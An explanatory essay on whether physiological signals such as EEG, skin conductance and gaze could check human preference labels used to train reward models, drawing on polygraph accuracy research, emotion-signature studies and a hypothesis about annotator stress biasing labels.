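# Can physiological signals validate human preference labels for reward learning?

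## Preference labels, how they fail, and the signals proposed to check them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' outputs. Developers use it where nobody can write a rule that separates good outputs from bad, as with tactful advice or a readable summary. An annotator, usually a paid worker, reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The recorded choice is a preference label. Developers use many thousands of these labels to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then use its scores to train the AI system itself. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the cost of collecting human labels at hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. AI models now supply some of the labels, and the mix of human and AI labels behind current systems is not public.

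Some human labels are bad. An annotator may click without reading, or may want a particular answer to win whatever its merits. In either case, the label records only that A beat B. Researchers have therefore suggested also recording mostly involuntary signals from the annotator, such as sweating, changes in pupil size or the brain's electrical activity. If the body responded differently when a label was bad, developers could discard that label or give it less weight.

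### How labels become a reward

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the outcome of paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and that people's choices are a noisy reflection of the strengths. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

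P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that an annotator will pick A. Scores of 11 and 10 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. A difference of 3 would give 0.95.

To train the reward model on the labels, developers compute a loss for each pair, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the annotator chose, and adjust the model to reduce this loss. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. The slope of the loss determines how strongly each label affects the difference between the scores. Its size is 0.27 for the label that agrees with the model and 0.73 for the label that disagrees. So if A really is the better answer, a wrong label affects the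 scores almost three times as strongly as a right one.

The formula allows for error, since it predicts that 27 annotators in 100 will choose B. But it models all of that error as one kind of noise that shrinks as the gap between the answers grows, and it has no term for an annotator's reasons. A label also does not record whether an answer is correct. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just the less bad of the two. Calling a label bad therefore requires a standard from outside the data, and that standard depends on the kind of failure.

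### Four kinds of bad label

A label is insincere when the annotator knows it does not match their own judgement. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena compare answers from two unnamed models, and the site uses their votes to rank the models. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) describes how a developer could cheat by entering a question, running a program that recognises the developer's own model from its answer, and voting for that answer. The program recognised at least 91% of the answers from each of three test models. When a tenth of the site's votes were simulated as cast this way, all three models rose by at least four places. Such a vote is insincere if the developer reads both answers, thinks the rival's is better and still votes for their own. If the whole procedure is automated, there is no annotator whose physiological signals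 could be recorded. Annotators whose labels train a reward model can have a similar motive. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses labellers who misreport their preferences to pull the trained system towards what they want, and it defines a training method as strategyproof if no labeller can gain by doing so.

Carelessness is a more ordinary failure. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, tracked the gaze of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, as they judged chatbot answers, and found that some barely read them. Careless annotators know they did not read the answers and could say so if asked, but they have no view about which answer is better, so their labels don't contradict anything they believe. About half of blind clicks will pick the better answer by luck, so even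 a perfect detector of carelessness would discard many correct labels.

A mistaken label comes from an annotator who is trying to answer correctly and believes the label is right. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, illustrate this with two annotators who check the claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures. The one without medical knowledge marks this true claim false on two trials. Given two chatbot answers, the same annotator would presumably prefer the one that denied the link, especially if it sounded confident, since *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer.

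Chew and colleagues distinguish that lasting error from a lapse, in which a tired or distracted annotator gets something wrong that they previously got right. In their example, a person agrees on one trial that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, then denies it on the next. Because the person knows the answer, they may notice the slip a moment after clicking. This makes a lapse far easier to detect than the vitamin D error for a method that looks for signs of a noticed error.

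An unformed preference is harder to identify, because the annotator had no stable opinion and made one up when asked. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and then justify their choices. On four trials each, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They missed 91% of these swaps. One participant, comparing two explanations of why people call Lucifer the morning star, chose the one about the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate. A missed swap does not prove that no preference existed. People may trust the page over their memory, and some participants who did not report a swap gave reasons that fitted their original choice. Still, a person who will defend either answer has little settled judgement for a label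 to reflect.

This last failure concerns the method's basic assumptions. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists among the assumptions the method inherited that human preferences exist and that all of them can be measured. It notes that some behavioural economists doubt even the first.

These cases are hard to tell apart from the labels alone. Zhao and colleagues found that, on questions of taste, random votes from annotators who do not care often look the same as honest votes. They recruited four computer science students, gave them clear guidelines and unlimited time, and had them rate answers to open-ended questions. The students' agreement was mostly low, and on some measures worse than chance. Disagreement with other annotators is therefore weak evidence of carelessness on such questions, which is much of the reason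 to look for a signal outside the labels. But lie detection was designed for people who hold one judgement and report another, and only the insincere annotator, of the four kinds, does this.

### The signals

The table lists the signals that come up most often. The response times are approximate textbook values. EEG stands for electroencephalography and fNIRS for functional near-infrared spectroscopy.

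| Signal | What it measures | How fast it responds | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | Sweat-gland activity, as a change in how well the skin carries a small current | Begins 1–3 seconds after an event | Two electrodes on the fingers or palm |
| Heart rate | Time between heartbeats | Shifts over the next few beats, so a few seconds | Chest electrodes, or an optical sensor on finger or wrist |
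| Breathing | Rate and depth of breaths | One or more breaths, so several seconds | Stretch belt around the chest or abdomen |
| Pupil size | Widening with effort, arousal or surprise, and with dimmer light | Begins within about half a second, peaks after 1–2 seconds | Infrared eye tracker and steady lighting |
| Gaze | Where the eyes point, and for how long | A new resting point every 0.2–0.3 seconds | Eye tracker or, less precisely, a webcam |
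| Facial muscles | Electrical activity in the muscles that frown and smile | Within about a second | Small electrodes on the brow and cheek |
| EEG | Voltage at the scalp from activity in the brain's outer layer | Tenths of a second or less | Electrode cap or headset |
| fNIRS | Blood oxygen near the brain's surface, using infrared light | Peaks after roughly 5 seconds | Cap or headband with lights and detectors |

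The signals' speeds matter because an annotator may spend a minute or more reading two long answers. If skin conductance rises three seconds after its cause, the cause could be any of several sentences, or a distraction such as an incoming email. EEG is fast enough to separate these events, but the analyst has to know when each one happened, and nobody marks the moment an annotator notices a false statement. Recording gaze at the same time could help by showing which words the annotator was looking at.

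Mouse movement is missing from the table because it is behaviour, not physiology. Chang and colleagues recorded it alongside gaze, about ten times a second, using only equipment that office workers already have. Annotators have full control over how they move the mouse. The distinction between behaviour and physiology is not perfectly clear, though, since people can also direct their gaze and hold their breath.

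### The proposal to record annotators

*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) makes the most explicit proposal to use these signals in preference labelling. Donoso argues that what a person writes, says or clicks captures only part of the much richer brain activity behind it, so a brain recording could contain information that the click leaves out. Donoso calls the method reinforcement learning from human brain. Annotators would rate outputs as they do now, but while wearing an EEG headset or lying in a functional MRI scanner. Donoso expects the headset to add little to the cost of a session. The scanner is slower and more expensive but can record deep brain regions. Eye movements, heart rate, skin conductance and facial muscle activity could supplement the brain data.

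Donoso suggests several uses for the recordings, but only some of them would check labels. The most relevant use is weighting each rating by a neural signal of the annotator's confidence. The paper gives no formula for this, but the simplest version would multiply the loss for each pair by a number between 0 and 1. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.2 would cut the pull of the wrong label from 0.73 to about 0.15. Markers of effort could also identify pairs that are hard or ambiguous to judge. Donoso does give a formula for adding a brain-derived value signal to the reward itself, so that the AI system learns to produce outputs that evoke the signal. This treats the brain as a second source of preferences and does not correct errors in the labels.

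Two earlier lines of work resemble this second use. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) derives a robot's reward from error-related potentials, which are brief changes in the brain's electrical activity when a person notices an error. It uses these signals because they arise automatically. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (2026) examines whether EEG classifiers for mental workload and agreement, built in controlled tasks, still work in conversation with an AI system. Both papers treat the brain signal as feedback in its own right.

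Donoso's paper is theoretical and reports no experiment. Weighting labels by confidence helps only to the extent that confident labels are more often right, so it may not address all four failures. An annotator who clicked blindly or had no real opinion might well show low confidence, and there the weighting would help. But the annotator who is wrong about vitamin D may be entirely confident, and so may the developer who votes against a judgement they are sure of. Much of the evidence that Donoso cites for value and confidence signals also comes from functional MRI, while the affordable version of the proposal uses EEG, which locates activity poorly and mostly records the outer layer of the brain. Donoso hopes that future methods will predict one kind of recording from the other. An EEG headset would also have to improve on annotators' own reports of how sure they are, which many labelling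 interfaces already collect by asking whether A is slightly or much better than B.

### What it would take to validate a label

The vocabulary for judging any such check comes from medical and engineering diagnosis. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by the US science academies' advisory body, applies it to lie detectors, and it carries over to labels without much change. Take 1,000 labels of which 100 are bad, and a test that flags 60 of the bad labels and 90 of the 900 good ones. (The numbers are invented.)

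- The base rate is the share of all labels that are bad before any testing, here 10%.
- Sensitivity is the share of bad labels that the test flags, here 60%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of good labels that the test flags, here 10%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged labels that really are bad: 60 out of 150, or 40%.

Positive predictive value follows from the other three:

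positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Most tests produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a label counts as flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both sensitivity and the false-positive rate. To compare tests without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that the test scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The National Research Council calculates that a test with an AUC of 0.8 classifies 72.5% of liars and 72.5% of truthful people correctly when the threshold is set to make accuracy equal for the two groups.

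To validate preference labels, a bodily signal must carry information about whether a label is correct beyond what the developer already has from the label and the text of both answers. A respectable AUC is not enough to show this. Suppose annotators' pupils widen on difficult pairs, and labels on difficult pairs are more often wrong. Pupil size would then predict bad labels, but it would add nothing if a language model could tell from the two answers that the pair is difficult. The National Research Council draws a similar distinction for the polygraph, between doing better than an indicator with no validity and improving on the background checks an investigator would run anyway. It treats the second comparison as a matter for deciding whether to use the test, and developers face the same decision about using bodily signals to check preference labels.

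Chang and colleagues come close to such a demonstration. A reward model that saw only the text predicted the workers' preferences with 55% accuracy, and adding gaze and mouse features raised this to 64%. But the model was predicting the label each worker gave, right or wrong, so the improvement does not show that the signals can tell correct labels from incorrect ones.

A trial also needs to rule out the effect of annotators believing that the equipment works. In one experiment that the National Research Council describes, 13 of 20 students connected to a fake lie detector admitted to having advance information about a test, compared with 1 of 20 who were not connected. Annotators in headsets might likewise label more carefully because they think someone can read their thoughts. That extra care could be useful, but a dummy headset would also produce it, so a fair trial would need a group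 wearing dummy headsets.

Finally, a trial needs an independent record of which labels were bad, and people can disagree about what it should contain. The National Research Council found this confusion in polygraph screening at the US Department of Energy. Officials said the programme existed to catch serious security breaches. Of the first 2,000 employees tested, 85 showed significant responses, and the department cleared them after they admitted minor infractions. Some in the programme then counted all 85 as successes. In a trial of preference labels, the record for an insincere label should show the annotator's private judgement, which an experimenter can establish in advance by instructing people to choose the answer they think worse. For a careless label, it should show whether the person read the answers, and for a mistaken one, it should contain an expert's verdict or a checkable fact.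 An unformed preference has no such record because the annotator had no prior judgement to recover, and a question of taste may have no correct answer either.

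## Why a bodily response does not by itself identify a lie or a mistake

A trial with good records could show that a bodily signal identifies bad labels from one group of annotators doing one task. Before trusting the signal with other people and other tasks, a developer would also want to know why it works. The National Research Council uses the term "construct validity" for a plausible account of the mechanism behind a test, with evidence for each step. Construct validity matters most where a realistic trial is hard to run. The Council was concerned with detecting spies, who do not volunteer for experiments, and annotators who secretly favour one company's model are unlikely to volunteer either.

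### The chain of inference

A physiological filter for preference labels relies on four steps. Giving a bad label puts the annotator in a particular mental state, that state changes the body, a sensor and a scoring rule capture the change, and the developer treats the score as evidence that the label was bad. Polygraph testing has the same structure. As the Council describes it, lying causes psychological arousal (agitation or heightened alertness), which causes physiological arousal. The machine records the physiological arousal, and the examiner scores it.

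Theorists disagree about which mental state lying produces. Some say liars react because they fear punishment, others because their habit of telling the truth conflicts with their reason to lie, and others because their upbringing has tied lying to emotion. The National Research Council found that nobody had investigated any of these theories in detail for the polygraph, and that all of them also predict strong reactions from some truthful people. For example, a truthful person who expects to be falsely accused may be as frightened as a liar.

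The Council describes an experiment in which a participant picks a card and then sees it among several others. The participant's body responds differently to the chosen card when they deny having picked any of the cards, which is a lie about that card. It also does so when they claim to have picked all of them, which is a lie about every card except that one. The response therefore depends on the card's significance to the person, whether or not they are lying about it. An annotator who recognises an answer from their own company's model might react in the same way and then vote honestly.

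People also differ in how their bodies respond in a given state, and the same stressor can affect two people very differently. Even within one person, different physiological measures correlate only weakly, and in some tasks heart rate and skin conductance move in opposite directions. These measurements do not support an early theory that arousal raises activity throughout the body at once.

For this reason, polygraph examiners compare each person's responses to the questions under investigation with the same person's responses to other questions, rather than judging a response by its absolute size. Preference labelling has no ready-made set of comparison questions. A developer could compare an annotator's responses to different pairs of answers, but the pairs will differ in length, topic and difficulty, all of which can affect bodily responses. A fair comparison would need pairs matched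 on these features, with labels already known to be good.

### Reasoning backwards from the response

In a typical lie-detection experiment, researchers tell some people to lie and measure how often a strong response follows. This gives the test's sensitivity. A filter depends on its positive predictive value, the probability of a lie given a response, which can be very different. Statisticians call confusing the two the fallacy of the transposed conditional, or the prosecutor's fallacy. For example, a prosecutor may tell a jury how unlikely a positive test would be if the defendant were innocent, when the jury needs to know how likely innocence is given the positive test. More precise sensors do not remove this problem, as the Council points out, because even a perfect recording of sweating does not show what caused it.

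Bayes' rule shows how far a response should change a developer's mind. In odds form, it is:

odds of insincerity after a strong response = odds before × P(strong response | insincere) / P(strong response | sincere)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose 40% of insincere labels and 20% of sincere ones come with a strong response, so the ratio is 2. If the developer initially thinks one in ten of an annotator's labels is insincere, the odds of insincerity are 1 to 9. A strong response raises them to 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%, so the label is still much more likely to be sincere. The absence of a strong response lowers the probability only from 10% to about 8%.

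Even a perfectly sensitive test, in which every insincere label produced a strong response, would raise the ratio in this example only to 5 (100% divided by 20%) and the probability of insincerity to about 36%. Even odds require a ratio of 9, which is possible only if fewer sincere labels produce strong responses. The accuracy of a filter that discards labels therefore depends heavily on how often honest annotators respond strongly for other reasons.

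How often honest annotators respond strongly will vary with the work. If they respond strongly to 40% of pairs about violence, and insincere labels also come with strong responses 40% of the time, the likelihood ratio for those pairs is 1 and a strong response carries no information about whether the label is sincere. Repeated measurement reduces only random error. An annotator who is nervous about being recorded may respond strongly all afternoon, and averaging those readings would make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

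### Whether emotions have bodily signatures

The ratio could be much higher if a dishonest annotator's fear or guilt had its own recognisable pattern, because an analyst could then distinguish it from disgust at a violent passage. Psychologists have argued for about a century over whether emotions have such patterns in the autonomic nervous system, which controls heartbeat, sweating and other usually involuntary functions.

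In *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018) pooled about 200 studies that induced emotions in the laboratory, for example with films or mental imagery, and compared bodily activity during each emotion with activity beforehand. Skin conductance responses rose by 0.45 standard deviations for anger and for sadness, 0.48 for disgust, 0.50 for happiness and 0.61 for fear. The rise for neutral material was 0.15, too small to distinguish from zero. Skin conductance therefore gives some indication that a person feels something, but it hardly distinguishes fear from happiness. No other measure was specific to one emotion either, and results for the same emotion often varied widely between studies.

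Several measures together might distinguish emotions that no single measure can, so Siegel and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise the five emotions and the neutral condition from a combination of measures. It was right 31.5% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing evenly among the six categories. But the categories were unequal in size. Anger accounted for roughly 31% of the study groups in the main analysis, so if the classifier's cases had a similar mix, always answering "anger" would have done about as well. The test was hard, however, because the classifier worked from each study's averages, and more than half the values were missing and had to be estimated. Complete recordings from one person might allow better results.

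Defenders of bodily signatures reply that laboratory emotions are often too weak to produce them. If so, the signatures are unlikely to help with labelling, because a dishonest click probably stirs less emotion than a frightening film. Some evidence does support distinct signatures. Lench, Flores and Bench claimed support for distinct emotions in a 2011 meta-analysis, but Lindquist, Siegel and colleagues disputed that reading in *The Hundred-Year Emotion War* (2013). *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* (2022) reports that certain autonomic states appeared more often during some emotional video clips than others. Its participants were healthy older adults who all saw the clips in the same order, so fatigue may have contributed to the difference.

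Brain scans have produced a similar dispute. *Identifying Emotions on the Basis of Neural Activation* (2013) describes a classifier that recognised emotional states from brain activity, including across different people. The paper interprets this result as modest support for biologically basic emotions but accepts that the rival view could also explain it. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* (2020) warns that such studies usually choose material that separates the emotions as cleanly as possible. Annotators' prompts are not selected that way. *The neurobiological basis of affect is consistent with psychological construction theory* (2022) reports no brain activation specific to anger, sadness or happiness.

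Evidence about facial expressions matters for any plan to record annotators' frowns and smiles. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional expressions reconsidered*, challenged the assumption that facial movements reveal emotions. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, they reviewed more than 1,000 findings and concluded that typical study designs miss how differently people show emotion in real life. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, pooled studies of whether six emotions occur with their predicted expressions. The average effect size for full expressions was 0.13, and they concluded there was no meaningful association.

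Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) drew the opposite conclusion from the same analyses in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*. They argued that the association was as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology. They may be right that faces and emotions are related, but an effect that is large for social psychology can still give a likelihood ratio not far above 1, in which case a facial expression would not be a good test for emotion in a single case.

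The signals do carry some cruder information about emotion. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* (2020) summarises research in which skin conductance and pupil size mainly follow how intense a feeling is, while heart rate and facial muscle activity are more closely related to whether it is pleasant. But a developer who flags annotators for frowning at the answer they choose might flag sound judgments, because someone comparing two answers about a serious illness may rightly choose the accurate one and still dislike reading it. Even a signal that identified fear perfectly would not show what the annotator was afraid of.

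### What each kind of bad label offers a sensor

Insincere labels come closest to the lies that polygraph theory describes, but an annotator who prefers one answer and clicks the other is not questioned about it and may expect no consequences, while a suspect is directly accused and may go to prison. If fear of punishment drives the bodily response, the annotator may show very little of it. The Council notes that a trivial lie may produce a much smaller response than a truthful account of a traumatic event.

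The theory that lying creates a conflict is more promising, since a dishonest annotator may have to suppress the urge to choose the better answer. But honest annotators face conflicts too. Someone who enjoys long, chatty answers may have to set that preference aside to correctly follow guidelines that favour short ones. People also respond less to a significant stimulus as it becomes familiar, so an annotator's hundredth dishonest vote may produce a weaker response than the first.

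To detect careless labels, a developer would look for the absence of a bodily response. An annotator who has not read the answers should show little effort, and perhaps little change in pupil size, but so could an expert who sees at once that one answer is wrong. Eye movements are a more direct check because reading requires them, so the developer does not have to infer an emotion. However, they cannot show that the annotator thought about what they read.

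An annotator who makes a sincere mistake, like the one in the vitamin D example, believes the wrong label is right and so has no guilt or unease to produce a bodily response. A signal of effort might detect some mistakes on hard pairs, but it would miss the confident ones. Lapses might also produce a bodily response, but whether the body can register an error that the person does not report is a separate experimental question.

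Signs of hesitation might mean that an annotator has no settled preference, but an annotator who reaches a stable view can also hesitate when choosing between two good answers that are close in quality. An annotator who makes up a preference quickly may feel no uncertainty, so a calm reading would not show that they had an opinion before being asked.

### Other causes of the same response

Many parts of ordinary labelling work could cause a bodily response. Prompts about abuse or suicide may distress an honest annotator, and hard technical pairs take effort. A tired annotator may respond less to everything while also making more errors. A tight deadline or a supervisor's criticism may raise the heart rate for reasons unrelated to the pair on screen. General physiology makes these effects reasonable to expect, but studies would have to measure their size in preference labelling.

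Some of these influences could disadvantage particular groups. The Council describes experiments in which members of stigmatised groups showed stronger cardiovascular signs of threat during tasks, though not at rest. In some, African American participants' blood pressure rose more during difficult test items. The participants wore sensors, as in a polygraph test, but had not been asked to lie. Subtracting each person's resting level would not correct for a difference that appears only during the task, so a filter based on these signals could discard more honest labels from some groups than from others.

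The topic of the prompt raises a similar problem. If honest annotators react to disturbing material, a filter that removes labels accompanied by strong bodily responses will remove many labels about self-harm and violence, where developers particularly need careful human judgement. Comparing bodily responses only among prompts on similar topics would reduce this problem if the developer had enough labels on each topic.

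### The rater-state hypothesis

These confounds would make a good label look bad, but strain might also change the label itself. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesise that annotators working under sustained stress may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. The evidence of psychological strain they cite comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they say direct evidence from preference ranking is limited.

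Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use hypothetical numbers to show how strain on annotators could bias a reward model. Suppose annotators in a normal state choose the more comforting of two answers half the time, strain raises that rate by 15 percentage points, and strained annotators supply a fifth of the labels. The overall rate would then rise by 3 points, to 53%. A reward model that fitted this rate exactly would score the comforting answer about 0.12 higher than it otherwise would. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove the shift, because the errors all favor the comforting answer. The real size of the effect, if there is one, is unknown.

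They also propose an audit that would measure the answers trained models write, without recording bodily signals. It uses 200 prompts, some about trauma or loneliness and others neutral, and scores features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings and how much it redirects the user to practical help. A planned pilot would test these measures on three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available language model. A positive result would not show that annotators' strain caused the pattern, because a company might have trained its model to sound warm on purpose, and an AI model, GPT-4o, supplied preference ratings for part of Tulu's training.

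If the hypothesis is correct, a filter for lies would probably miss the problem, because a strained annotator may sincerely prefer the comforting answer at that moment. Comparing each bodily response with the annotator's own recent average would also miss strain that had raised the average for weeks. A more direct test would track individual annotators' records to see whether their preference for validating answers grows as they read more distressing material, but only the companies that hold such records could run it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also suggest controlled experiments that compare people's ratings under neutral conditions and induced stress, with ethical review because the experiments could retraumatise participants. Adding bodily recordings to such an experiment would show whether any sensor could identify the people whose preferences had shifted.

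## How accurate polygraph tests are in laboratory and field studies

Researchers have tested the polygraph for decades, longer than any other physiological check on what people report, and they often had an independent record of who was lying. Examiners mainly use the comparison question test, to look for signs of deception, and the concealed information test, to look for signs that a person recognises something.

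### The comparison question test

A polygraph session begins with an interview that lasts from 30 minutes to two hours or more. According to the National Research Council, the examiner explains the test, discusses the matter under investigation and may base some of the questions on what the examinee says. Some examiners also stage a demonstration in which the examinee picks a playing card and then denies picking it. The demonstration is meant mainly to convince the examinee that the machine can detect lies.

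The examiner then records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while asking a series of yes-or-no questions, usually repeating the series several times. Relevant questions concern the matter under investigation, such as whether the examinee took the money from the safe. Comparison questions concern wrongdoing in general, such as whether the examinee has ever stolen anything. In the probable-lie version, the examiner encourages the examinee to answer no, assuming that most people have stolen something and will feel uneasy about denying it. In the directed-lie version, the examiner tells the examinee to lie, for example by denying ever lying before the age of 20. In theory, innocent people react more strongly to the comparison questions and guilty people to the relevant ones.

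The examiner typically scores the charts by comparing the reactions to each relevant question and a comparison question, one sensor at a time, on a seven-point scale. A score of +3 means a much stronger reaction to the comparison question, −3 means a much stronger reaction to the relevant question, and 0 means no clear difference. Three relevant questions, three sensors and three runs produce 27 scores, which the examiner adds up. If the thresholds are +6 and −6, a total of +10 counts as truthful, −10 as deceptive and +2 as inconclusive. The result therefore depends as much on the comparison questions as on the relevant ones. If a comparison question about past thefts does not bother an innocent person, they may react more strongly to the accusation and fail.

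### The concealed information test

A concealed information test works more like a multiple-choice exam. In a burglary case, the examiner might name five ways into the house, only one of which the burglar used, and the examinee denies using any of them. The burglar should recognise the true one. People react to a significant item with an orienting response, in which they sweat more, their heart slows and their breathing becomes shallower. An innocent person has no reason to single out the true item if the police have kept it secret and the false ones are equally plausible.

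*Effects of Mood on Psychophysiological Detection of Concealed Information* (Elaad and Zvi, 2023) describes a typical laboratory version. In the study, 108 students stole an envelope in a mock theft and then tried to hide what they knew about it. The test had six questions about details such as the colour of the envelope and the sum of money inside. Each question began with a neutral item to absorb the initial reaction. The true item and four false ones followed in random order, and then the same five appeared again. With about 20 seconds between items, all 66 took around 22 minutes.

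One common scoring method, devised by the psychologist David Lykken, gives two points when the true item produces the strongest response in its set and one point when it produces the second strongest. Matsuda, Nittono and Allen (2012), in *The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test*, point out that this method ignores the size of the difference, so a response three times as large as the next earns the same score as one that is slightly larger. Many laboratories instead measure how many standard deviations each response lies from the examinee's average, and average these scores over repetitions and sensors.

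An innocent person's score on the concealed information test depends on chance, so the examiner can calculate the false-positive rate in advance. With one run of six questions and five items each, an innocent person has about an 8% chance of scoring 7 or more out of 12 under Lykken's method, and about a 1% chance of scoring 9 or more. Ben-Shakhar (2012), in *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, counts this protection of the innocent among the test's main advantages. Examiners can't calculate the false-positive rate of the comparison question test in advance, because nobody can predict how strongly an innocent person will react to an accusation.

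### The 2003 review

The National Research Council found 194 separate studies of polygraph accuracy and judged that only 57 met minimal scientific standards and reported usable numbers. These 57 covered 3,681 examinations, most of them of students, military trainees and other volunteers in laboratories. In the 52 laboratory datasets, the median AUC was 0.86, and the middle half of the results ranged from 0.81 to 0.91. An AUC of 0.86 corresponds to correctly classifying about 78% of liars and 78% of truthful people. The seven field datasets had a median of 0.89, which the Council could not distinguish statistically from the laboratory median. In the laboratory, concealed information tests did slightly better than comparison question tests, with medians of 0.88 and 0.85, but that difference could also be due to chance.

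Results varied widely around these medians. Among studies using a threshold that misclassified about 10% of truthful people as deceptive, sensitivity ranged from 43% to 100%. The Council found that the studies' test formats, quality and funding explained little of the variation. Accuracy did not improve over time. The median AUC was 0.94 for datasets reported before 1980 and 0.85 for the 30 most recent. These results therefore give little basis for predicting how well such a test would work for a new purpose.

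The quality of the research was low. Reviewers rated each of the 57 studies from 1 (best) to 5. Only 18% scored 2 or better for internal validity (whether the design supported the study's conclusions), and only 9% did for relevance to real use. The Council concluded that polygraph tests about specific incidents can separate lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least with people who have not learned how to defeat them.

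It also judged that the published figures almost certainly overstate accuracy in real investigations. Medical tests similarly seldom do as well in general use as in early evaluations, which use expert technicians and patients with clear-cut conditions. Mock crimes are just as clear-cut, because every participant knows whether they committed the crime and is tested soon afterwards. Higher stakes could raise or lower accuracy, because they may strengthen the reactions of both guilty and innocent suspects.

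The Council was most doubtful about screening, in which an agency tests employees or applicants without suspecting them of any particular act. The questions have to be general, for example about unauthorised foreign contacts, so they are similar to comparison questions, and examinees may not be sure what a truthful answer would be. Liars are also rare in screening, whereas in studies of specific incidents about half of the examinees are often guilty. Only one study reported results from real screening, and it covered 769 applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport. The study did not meet the Council's minimum standards, and its AUC of 0.81 was in the lowest quarter of results.

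A simulated screening study for the US Defense Department had a higher AUC of 0.90, but its procedure favoured the test. Participants who were lying were told to confess as soon as the examiner confronted them. If the examiner accused a truthful participant, who then didn't confess, the examiner could look for another explanation for the strong response and have that person removed from the study. Nobody looked for similar reasons to remove the liars the examiner had caught. A labelling trial could have the same bias if researchers dropped a flagged label whenever an honest annotator could explain the response, perhaps by mentioning a phone call.

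In several screening experiments, examiners could tell better than chance which people were lying, but they could not reliably tell which answers were the lies. Two other studies reported some success at identifying the false answers, so the evidence is mixed. A filter for preference labels would need this ability, because the developer wants to remove an annotator's bad labels and keep the good ones.

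### How confessions inflate field accuracy

Researchers who study real cases usually rely on confessions to determine who was guilty, but the test result itself affects who confesses. The National Research Council gives an example with 300 guilty suspects, of whom 200 fail the test and 100 pass. Police get confessions from 30% of those who fail (60 people) but only 10% of those who pass (10 people). A researcher who counts only confirmed cases will see 70 guilty suspects, 60 of whom failed, and will report a sensitivity of 86% instead of the true 67%.

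When a field study relies on confessions to establish who was guilty, a polygraph test that does no better than chance can appear perfectly accurate. Suppose officers test suspects one at a time, interrogate the first person who fails and then stop testing. If that person is guilty and confesses, the researcher records a correct result, and the confession also clears anyone who passed earlier. If that person is innocent, nobody confesses, the case stays unsolved and the error never enters the study. Having a second examiner score the charts without knowing the outcome does not help, because the errors are already missing from the sample.

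A trial of preference labels could go wrong in the same way. In the earlier example of 1,000 labels, a test flagged 60 of the 100 bad ones. If reviewers check every flagged label but only a tenth of the others, they will find those 60 and about 4 of the remaining 40. The test will then appear to have caught 60 out of 64 bad labels, or 94%. Developers can correct this more easily than police can. They can choose the tenth of unflagged labels at random, hide the test results from the reviewers and count each bad label found in that tenth as ten.

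### The dispute since 2003

*A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021) pooled 138 datasets with 11,053 decisions, including many that appeared after the 2003 review. Charles Honts, who defends the test, is a psychologist and also works as a polygraph examiner. The paper's main measure is the correlation between the truth (−1 for guilty, +1 for innocent) and the test result (−1 for deceptive, 0 for inconclusive, +1 for truthful). The average correlation was 0.69, where a perfect test would score 1 and a useless one 0. In 11 studies near the median, 86% of decisions were correct, excluding inconclusive results.

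Honts and colleagues concluded that the polygraph works in much the same way in the laboratory and in the field, and that experiments, if anything, underestimate its accuracy. Critics had long argued that laboratory studies are poor evidence of how the test performs in real investigations, because a volunteer in a mock crime has no reason to feel fear or guilt. Honts and colleagues reasoned that, if so, the test should behave very differently when more is at stake. They found a correlation of 0.61 in experiments that offered no incentive, about 0.65 in those that offered some reward or penalty, and 0.76 in the field.

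Most of that trend comes from the field studies. Among the experiments, the effect of incentives was too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly all of the field studies used confessions to establish the truth, which could raise measured accuracy even if the test worked no better in the field. Honts and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and call the field methods "surprisingly and disturbingly invariant".

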